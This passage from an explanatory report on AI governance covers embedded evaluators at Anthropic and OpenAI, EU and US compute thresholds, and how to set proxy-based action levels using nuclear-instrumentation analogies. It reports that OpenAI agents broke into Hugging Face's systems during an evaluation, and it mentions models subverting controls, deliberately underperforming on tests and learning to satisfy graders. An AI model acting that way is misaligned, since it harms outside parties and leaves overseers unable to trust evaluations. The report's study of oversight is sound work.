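Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail describing how people reviewed the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests have, what the developers did to prevent leaks, and how models score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI did not meet this standard when it retired SWE-bench Verified and withdrew support for SWE-Bench Pro, because it published its conclusions without the labels for individual tasks.

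Outside organisations can have conflicts of interest too. The Decoder notes that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Independence therefore depends on who runs the test, who pays for it and who can see the questions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises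 but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six members. They can't see user data, legal material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand.

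Anthropic also chose Accenture as an evaluator, which is harder to reconcile with its own rule that evaluators should not depend on the company they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner satisfied.

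OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, whose tasks differ considerably:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Scale or main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
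| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the task closest to a proxy audit, a review of whether OpenAI's internal tests measure what they should. Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish its findings.

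Critics said that these terms gave assessors far less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

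Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often also approves the individual assessors. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

These restrictions matter because an evaluator can't estimate the violation rate among records that could not be sampled. Suppose an evaluator can sample freely from 80% of a company's records and finds violations in 1% of them. If the other 20% are similar, the overall rate is 1%. But if the company chose what to withhold, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, and a larger sample of the open records would not narrow that range.

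Apollo Research has negotiated a partial remedy, the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal, so readers can learn that evidence is missing, though not what it would have shown.

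Time is another limit. In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who rely on such agents are also using a model judge, and need a labelled sample to measure how often it is wrong.

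## Legal and company limits that rest on proxies

An administrative limit is a rule by a government or organisation that requires someone to act or stop when a measured value crosses a stated level. An error in the measurement can therefore change who has to do so, as well as mislead readers as an error in a benchmark table would. For advanced AI, governments have mostly tied these limits to training compute, while developers have tied theirs to what a model can do.

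### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including capability evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should assess with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law also uses training compute as a proxy for these capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total.

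A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can argue at the same time that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, so a provider can contest the proxy with evidence about what it is meant to measure.

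The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria from an annex to the Act, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. A question-and-answer page by the European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

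A provider can count the operations used to train its model, so it knows when it has passed 10²⁵ and must notify the Commission. A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities below that level must also notify the Commission, but it has no numerical threshold for judging when the model has reached that point. The rule is therefore more likely to catch a large, harmless model than a smaller, dangerous one.

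Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. By April 2026, it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

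Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendments delayed other parts of the Act but not these duties. In late November, the European Commission still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

### Triggers in the United States

US rules have used a figure ten times as high. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

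In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that used the same figure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the bill as covering models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he questioned whether cost and compute were the right basis for regulation.

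An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to likely match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have kept the limit from drifting by tying it to a fixed level of ability, but the final version dropped the clause.

Newsom signed a later bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A state department must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

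### What 10²⁵ operations can buy

Even if every developer counts its operations perfectly, the meaning of the count drifts, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that once took C operations will take

C / gᵗ

operations after t years.

Published estimates of g vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites figures from 3 to 60. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a central estimate of about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. The choice makes an enormous difference after only three years:

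| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years for what took 10²⁵ | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²³ | Lowest estimate cited by Barnett |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²² | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues |
| 20× | 1.3 × 10²¹ | Ho and colleagues, using only Llama 3.1 models |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | Highest estimate cited by Barnett |

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, began by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

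capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, b stays the same, so the slope gives k. Its average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, the logarithm of compute can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 a year, which is a factor of about 6.

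The weakest part of this estimate is k, which comes from three families of four Llama models each. The first two families give yearly gains of 5× and 4×, and the third gives 20×. Ho and colleagues don't know why the third is so different. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which they had too little data to test.

The same scale shows roughly how much ability can grow while the compute count stays fixed. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If b rises by about 0.3 a year, a developer who started from GPT-4's methods and never used more compute would reach GPT-5's score in about three and a half years. It would take about ten years at the low end of the range, 0.1 a year, and about two years at the high end, 0.5 a year.

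### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

France and Germany want to raise the EU threshold, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Both positions can make sense because they rest on different assumptions about what the threshold is meant to measure.

According to the European Commission, updates should ensure that the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models, which means raising it as those models use more compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 64 in three years. Over that period, a threshold that kept pace would have risen from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶, while one meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have fallen to 4.6 × 10²² at the sixfold rate. The first is nearly 14,000 times the second.

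A target that moves with the most advanced models suits dangers that nobody has seen before, since these are likely to appear first in those models. For known dangers, a fixed level of capability is a better target, because a model that can help someone produce a pathogen does not become harmless when a better model exists, although defences may have improved in the meantime. Article 51 can be read either way, since its examples of reasons to amend the threshold are algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Until the Commission decides which target it wants, nobody can say whether the 10²⁵ threshold is too high or too low.

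Ansari describes a proposal by Erben and others to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. This would reduce the number of models that need attention, but it would not address small models that match the large models of two years earlier.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Developers can also add ability in ways that use little training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four of them:

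| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% less training compute |
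| Extra compute in use | Lets the model reason for longer or try many answers | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute in use |

A tenfold saving would cut the compute a model needs from 5 × 10²⁵ operations to 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for such savings when counting compute, and including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. But most estimates of the savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. The techniques may also overlap, so multiplying their savings together could overstate the combined effect.

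Compute used to run a model is the hardest of these to fit into a limit on training, because it comes after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU rules, the US rules and the UK's voluntary approach all leave it out. As an illustration, the paper suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length.

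The developer or user pays for this extra compute again with every answer. Using 1,000 times as much would be far too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but someone with a single valuable or dangerous problem to solve could afford it. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses need a lot of compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that authorities already monitor. This is somewhat reassuring under the strict monitoring regime Barnett has in mind, but the EU and US rules do not create one.

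The count may also be wrong. Ansari notes that the EU and US rules relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records could serve as a check, but they do not cover a developer's own data centres or show the total when a developer splits its training among several providers.

### Hooker's criticism and the case for a cheap filter

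The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues broadly against these limits in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises it, the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Much of a model's ability also depends on how people use it after training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold encourages providers to keep their models just below it without making them less dangerous, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

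Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but note that developers can estimate it before training begins, that it costs almost nothing to calculate, and that outsiders can check it to some extent. They therefore recommend using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, with evaluations used to determine what precautions each model needs. Ansari largely agrees, calling thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

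The defence is persuasive for models above the threshold. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the mistake leads to one unnecessary evaluation, and the EU's rebuttal procedure can correct it. A dangerous model below the threshold may never be evaluated, so nobody discovers the mistake. Efficiency gains, distillation and longer reasoning all produce this second, more harmful kind of error. A filter has to err on the side of including too many models, but a fixed threshold catches a shrinking share of the models it was meant to catch.

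The defence also fails if the limit is a ban. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. If that threshold were too high, no later evaluation would correct it, because developers could legally train anything below it. Barnett expects governing AI through compute to become infeasible if people can eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

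### Recalibrating the threshold with capability tests

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a way to update the threshold. Regulators would choose a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold when a model reaches a given level with less compute than earlier models needed. For example, if a score of 70 once took 10²⁵ operations and a new model gets the same score with 2 × 10²⁴, regulators would lower the threshold to 2 × 10²⁴ or below.

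One of the proposal's authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and the proposed threshold would trigger such a pause. The method of updating the threshold could work equally well for a duty to report. It uses capability tests to adjust the threshold but does not rely on them to detect every danger, which Al Ramiah and colleagues think they cannot do. Compute remains the trigger, so a developer still knows before training whether the rule applies.

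Errors in the tests carry over into the threshold. If a small model has memorised the questions, efficiency will appear to have improved more than it has, and regulators will lower the threshold too far. If a developer keeps an efficient model private, or the model deliberately does badly on the tests, regulators will leave the threshold too high. Regulators also learn of an efficiency gain only after somebody has trained the model that reveals it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month delay leaves the threshold about 2.4 times too high. Al Ramiah and colleagues call for a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, but do not say how large it should be.

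### Capability thresholds in company policies

Companies can test their own models before release, so they can base limits on more direct measures of danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. The pledge allowed them to base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the conditions of use.

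Most companies chose to base their limits on capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. A direct estimate of risk would be closer to what matters, but for rare catastrophes its range may be too broad to help set a limit. A capability such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon" still has to be tested, so most company limits use a test score as a proxy for a capability and that capability as a proxy for a risk. The laboratory trial in which models helped novices much less than written tests had suggested is an example of a gap between test scores and capability.

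### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make new dangers appear faster than people can prepare for them. AI crosses the threshold when it causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This definition is easy to understand, but nobody can measure such a doubling directly.

Anthropic also publishes two figures that seem relevant. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Yet in a September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling.

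These results are compatible. The first figure measures who wrote the code that Anthropic accepted. It does not show how long people spent specifying and reviewing that code, or whether the code led to better models. Suppose that a share c of all research time goes into writing code and that AI makes this part s times as fast. If nothing else changes, research as a whole becomes

1 / (1 − c + c/s)

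times as fast. If c is 40%, an invented value, and AI makes coding five times as fast, research becomes 1.47 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.67. A doubling would be impossible from faster coding alone unless coding had taken up at least half of the time.

The formula leaves out some possible benefits. When code is easier to produce, researchers may run experiments they would otherwise have skipped, and one good idea from a model could speed up progress without adding much code. The share of code alone therefore can't establish or rule out a doubling.

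The index of work that Claude leads is closer to the target because it covers research as well as coding. But it measures who directs the work, while the threshold depends on how much AI speeds the work up. With the index at 26%, if the work Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could complete 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much. Doubling their output would require an index of 50%. This rough estimate leaves out the time people spend supervising Claude, which lowers the real gain, and any help Claude gives with work that people lead, which raises it.

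Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the index may be too high, as the self-graded scores were in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment. Measuring any overestimate would require people to rate a sample independently.

Both figures are still useful as warnings. If the index keeps rising by about 25 points every six months, it will reach 50% in early 2027. Two readings are too few to establish a trend, but they are a good reason to check for a doubling more often.

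### Measuring a doubling directly

An auditor could try to measure the pace of progress itself. Ho and colleagues tested whether they could use their capability scores to detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of cases where the simulated pace had not changed. They recommend using it only to prompt further investigation.

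When applied to real models, the method showed that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year. This increase of 1.95 times, just short of a doubling, happened when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the faster progress after September 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress can therefore double for reasons other than AI doing research, and an evaluator can't identify the cause from the pace alone. To attribute the gain to AI, they would need a comparison, such as one between similar research teams working with and without it.

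Requiring a doubling to be sustained reduces false alarms but delays the response. If Anthropic waited for six months of doubled progress before concluding that it had crossed the threshold, it would already have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the doubling has occurred. The METR evaluators who now work inside the company could test that judgement if they get the records needed to estimate how fast research would have gone without Claude.

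### Early warnings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, defines its highest level of AI self-improvement in two ways. One is a leading indicator, a research agent with superhuman ability. The other is a lagging indicator, an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Either is enough. This avoids having to wait for a measured acceleration, although OpenAI then has to decide what counts as superhuman. (Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.)

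The framework openly treats test scores as proxies. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. A score that high can lead to slower and more expensive checks, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The process is weakest when a score is falsely low, because those checks may then never take place.

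OpenAI has sometimes acted before it was certain. In July 2025 it applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI therefore accepted that the safeguards might have been unnecessary. But case-by-case precautions are less predictable than a stated margin, because outsiders can't tell how much doubt would trigger safeguards next time.

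The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a warning stage. Its tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level, early enough that the model will not reach that level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert level for cyber attacks, but the company judged that the model had not yet reached the critical level.

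The 2024 version also aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which a raw compute count leaves out. But nobody knows the efficiency gain precisely. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, and a sixfold increase takes about seven months. If efficiency grows threefold a year instead, it takes about nine months, and if efficiency grows 60-fold, about four. A company that assumed threefold growth could test less than half as often as 60-fold growth would require.

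### Safety margins in the EU code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define levels of systemic risk, decide which levels are acceptable, and include a safety margin. The margin should allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. For their most capable models, developers must update their report to the Commission at least every six months.

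This covers most of the ways the earlier proxies went wrong. Considering past accuracy is especially useful because developers must compare old predictions with what happened. Raman and colleagues had recommended such margins a few months earlier, along with a clear base case for judging how much risk a model adds. But the code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it, so two developers with identical test results could both comply and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

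The code is also voluntary. A developer that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard the EU has officially recognised) is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, following the code does not create this presumption, and the Commission has not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models.

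## How to write a limit that rests on a proxy

The EU code of practice requires a safety margin but gives no method for calculating it. Other fields have such methods because their inspectors and engineers also have to enforce limits on quantities they can't measure exactly. They set a limit on the target quantity, then work backwards to an action level, the proxy reading at which someone must act to keep the target within that limit.

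### What the rule should contain

Suppose that a developer wants to keep a model's true success rate on a dangerous task below 20%. Expert reviewers can establish the true rate, but reviewing every update would take too long, so the developer relies on an automated grader between reviews. A complete rule for this invented case could look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit on the target quantity | Experts would judge fewer than 20% of the model's attempts successful |
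| Proxy between reviews | Pass rate from version 3 of the grader, on 200 new attempts before each update |
| Action level | 6% |
| Expiry date | Six months after the last expert review |
| Changes that end the calibration early | A new base model, grader version, set of tools or instructions, or any training on the grader's scores |
| Response if the reading reaches the action level, the calibration lapses or a check fails | No wider release, and a new expert review within 14 days; after that, the developer switches off the model's tools |
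| Who may change what | The safety team recalculates the action level by a published method; only the regulator may change the limit, the proxy or the method |

If the rule only capped the grader's score at 6%, it would become stricter or looser whenever the developer changed the grader, and nobody could tell whether 6% was still the right limit. The EU's compute threshold has this weakness, since the Commission has not settled which target the threshold stands for.

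### Deriving the action level

The action level is

limit − under-reading − margin for statistical error − allowance for drift.

To measure how much the grader understates the success rate, experts and the grader both mark the same 200 attempts. The experts count 40 successes and the grader counts 28, because it misses 14 real successes and accepts 2 failures. The grader therefore understates the success rate by 12/200, or 6 percentage points.

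This figure has a standard error of about 2 points. So does a new test of 200 attempts when the reading is near 9%. The two errors are independent, so together they have a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. Only an underestimate of the danger can break the limit, so the margin is one-sided, and for 95% confidence it is 1.645 × 2.8 = 4.7 points. Without drift, the action level is

20 − 6 − 4.7 = 9.3%.

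If the true success rate were 20%, the grader would report 14% on average, and statistical error would push its result below 9.3% one time in 20. Allowing 3 points for drift before the next review lowers the action level from 9.3% to 6.3%.

The developer has to measure the under-reading near the limit. This grader accepts 65% of successes and about 1% of failures, so it would give a rate of about 7.6% for a model with a true rate of 10%. Calibrating on that model, with its under-reading of only 2.4 points, would set the action level 3.6 points too high. The labelled sample should therefore come from models that succeed about 20% of the time. The developer also needs to label some of the current model's attempts to check that the grader's error rates are the same on them.

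When a limit is a minimum, the developer adds the terms instead of subtracting them. In the earlier invented example, the judge passed 80% of answers and overstated the true rate by 6.25 points, with a standard error of 1.9. If at least 70% of the answers had to be right, the action level would be about 79% before any drift allowance, so the reading of 80% would barely pass.

### How better evidence raises the level

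More labels and more test attempts shrink the statistical margin, and more frequent reviews leave less time for drift. If drift grows in proportion to time, the example gives these action levels:

| Expert labels | Test attempts | Time between reviews | Statistical margin (points) | Drift allowance (points) | Action level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 6 months | 4.7 | 3.0 | 6.3% |
| 800 | 200 | 6 months | 3.7 | 3.0 | 7.3% |
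| 800 | 800 | 6 months | 2.3 | 3.0 | 8.7% |
| 200 | 200 | 3 months | 4.7 | 1.5 | 7.8% |
| 800 | 800 | 3 months | 2.3 | 1.5 | 10.2% |

In this case, a developer who can collect 200 more labels every six months should use them for a second review, which would raise the action level by 1.5 points. Adding them to the existing review would raise it by only 0.6 points.

Sometimes the formula gives a number below zero. The gap for Zhou's mathematics grader grew by 23 points during training, and an allowance of that size would exceed the 20% limit. When this happens, the proxy can't support the limit, and the developer has to measure the target directly or find a better proxy.

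### Guard bands

In metrology, the science of measurement, a guard band is the distance between a limit and the most extreme reading an inspector will accept. The standard account is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from a joint committee of measurement bodies, reprinted by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). If an inspector accepts everything that measures within the limit, an item that measures almost exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of actually being outside it. Moving the acceptance point inwards makes bad items less likely to pass but good items more likely to fail.

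A common guard band is two standard uncertainties wide, which limits the chance of accepting a bad item to 2.3%. In the AI example, the guard band would then be 5.7 points instead of 4.7. The guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected every known systematic error, which is why the 6-point under-reading is a separate term in the formula.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a speed limit of 100 km/h before they issue a ticket. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, they should issue tickets only for readings above about 107 km/h. Whoever writes an AI limit must also choose between acting before a breach is likely and acting only once it is nearly certain. Acting early is better when the harm would be severe and irreversible.

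### Reactor power and neutron detectors

Operators of nuclear plants have to account for drift as well as random error. A reactor's licence limits its thermal power, the rate at which it produces heat. Neutron detectors around the core provide a fast proxy for thermal power, but a change in how neutrons are distributed in the core can alter the reading even if the power stays the same. Operators therefore compare the readings with a heat balance, a calculation of power from the flow and temperature of the water that carries the heat away.

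One plant's technical specifications, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), require this comparison every 24 hours. Operators must adjust the detectors' output if the heat balance exceeds it by more than 2% of the reactor's rated power. The requirement is one-sided because only detectors that read too low can hide excess power.

Other specifications in the NRC's records distinguish a heat balance check, which is a comparison, from a heat balance calibration, which is an adjustment. AI developers should make the same distinction. If they adjust a proxy without recording how far off it was, they lose the data they need to set a drift allowance.

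A proxy's error can change for several reasons. *Prediction of Reactor Thermal Heat Balance for Improved Mw Output*, by McEwan and Paquette, describes a reactor whose control system estimates power from temperature and flow in selected fuel channels. Refuelling and neutron-absorbing substances in the moderator shift the error over time, so the system can underestimate the power.

US regulations require a reactor's automatic protection to act before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard for choosing the instrument reading that triggers this protection. Engineers combine independent random errors statistically, add known biases, and allow for drift until the next calibration. The drift allowance matters because plants that allowed too little may have operated outside their permitted values.

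The standard's requirements for random error are stricter than those in the AI example. Each estimate should cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence, so engineers with less data need a wider margin. For ten past measurements, statistical tables for a normal distribution give a multiplier of 2.9 for the standard deviation, instead of 1.645. If engineers have too little data for such an estimate, they must use a bounding value, which the error should not exceed, and document their reasons for it. Most AI developers would be in this position because they have few comparable past reviews.

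The NRC guide also describes a disagreement about how to add up drift. Suppose a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% of an instrument's range per six months, and the plant calibrates the instrument every 24 months. Simply adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives an allowance of 1%. If the drift in each period is independent, some of it cancels out, and taking the square root of the sum of squares gives 0.5%. Simple addition is safer for AI, because repeated training against a proxy tends to push the error in one direction.

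### When the reference check is wrong

The heat balance can be wrong too. At the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, the operator, Exelon, used ultrasonic meters to correct the readings of older water-flow instruments called venturis. *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info* (King, 2006), an email from an NRC engineer, quotes the inspection finding. During periods between May 2000 and August 2003, the meters made reactor power look lower than it was, and Byron's Unit 1 ran at up to 102.62% of its licensed power. Inspectors rated the safety significance as very low because the fuel's protective cladding had not degraded.

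The daily comparison could not reveal this error because it treated the heat balance as correct. According to the NRC, the first clue was that Byron produced more power than the identical units at Braidwood. After repeated investigations, Exelon confirmed that all four units had exceeded their licensed power. Changes in the correction factor were another sign. In a bulletin that King attached, the supplier, Westinghouse, reported changes of up to about 1% between calibrations, when changes below 0.3% were normal. Westinghouse suspected that nearby equipment was interfering with the signal.

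According to an event report to the NRC, Exelon's operators simply fell back on the venturi readings without the suspect correction, and cut both Byron units to below 100% power by that measure. Other companies had the problem too. The NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment* attributes overpower at six plants to this type of meter and refers to a letter withdrawing approval for it.

Westinghouse advised users to reconfirm a meter's certification after changing nearby hardware or substantially raising a plant's licensed power. An AI rule that relies on expert reviewers needs a similar list of changes that require a new check. When the instructions change, a new group of reviewers starts grading, or an unfamiliar type of output appears, a second group should grade some of the same attempts.

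### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike a reactor, which doesn't learn to satisfy its detector, a model can learn in training to produce whatever the grader accepts. The grader's error may then grow much faster than past drift would suggest. A drift allowance can't cover this, so the calibration has to expire as soon as the model is trained on the grader's scores.

Thermal power is also measured in megawatts, which mean the same thing at every plant. A success rate on dangerous tasks depends on which tasks the developer chose, what tools the model had and how many attempts it got. The rule has to specify these conditions, or a developer could stay under 20% by choosing harder tasks.

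Reactor operators can run a heat balance every day, while an expert review may take weeks. Reactor designers also know roughly what happens at 102% of licensed power, but nobody knows how much worse a success rate of 22% would be than one of 20%.

### Expiry, fallback and authority

If nothing happens when a calibration expires, a developer has little reason to pay for a new one. The rule should therefore treat an expired calibration like a reading at the action level.

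The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors include a precise fallback in which missing evidence counts against normal operation and each step has a deadline. If one of the neutron channels that protect against high power fails, operators normally have 72 hours to put it in the tripped state, where it counts as a vote to shut the reactor down. They must then reduce power to 75% or less by hour 78, unless they follow an alternative that can include measuring the power distribution every 12 hours with detectors inside the core.

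Some responses are proportional to the size of the problem. If the power imbalance between the quarters of the reactor core exceeds its limit, operators must reduce power by at least 3% for each 1% of imbalance. An AI developer could similarly restrict access in stages, for example by first removing the model's tools and then limiting it to approved users.

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend a wider margin for such models, such as a threshold halfway to human expert level. The drift allowance would also have to cover all later fine-tuning by other people, for as long as anyone uses the model.

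It also matters who can change each number. The NRC can approve a programme that lets a plant revise its trip settings without amending its licence, if the plant uses a calculation method the NRC has accepted. An AI regulator could approve the method and let developers recalculate the action level after each review. But changing the 20% limit is a decision about how much danger to accept, so it should not be up to the company that wants to release the model.

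### Objections

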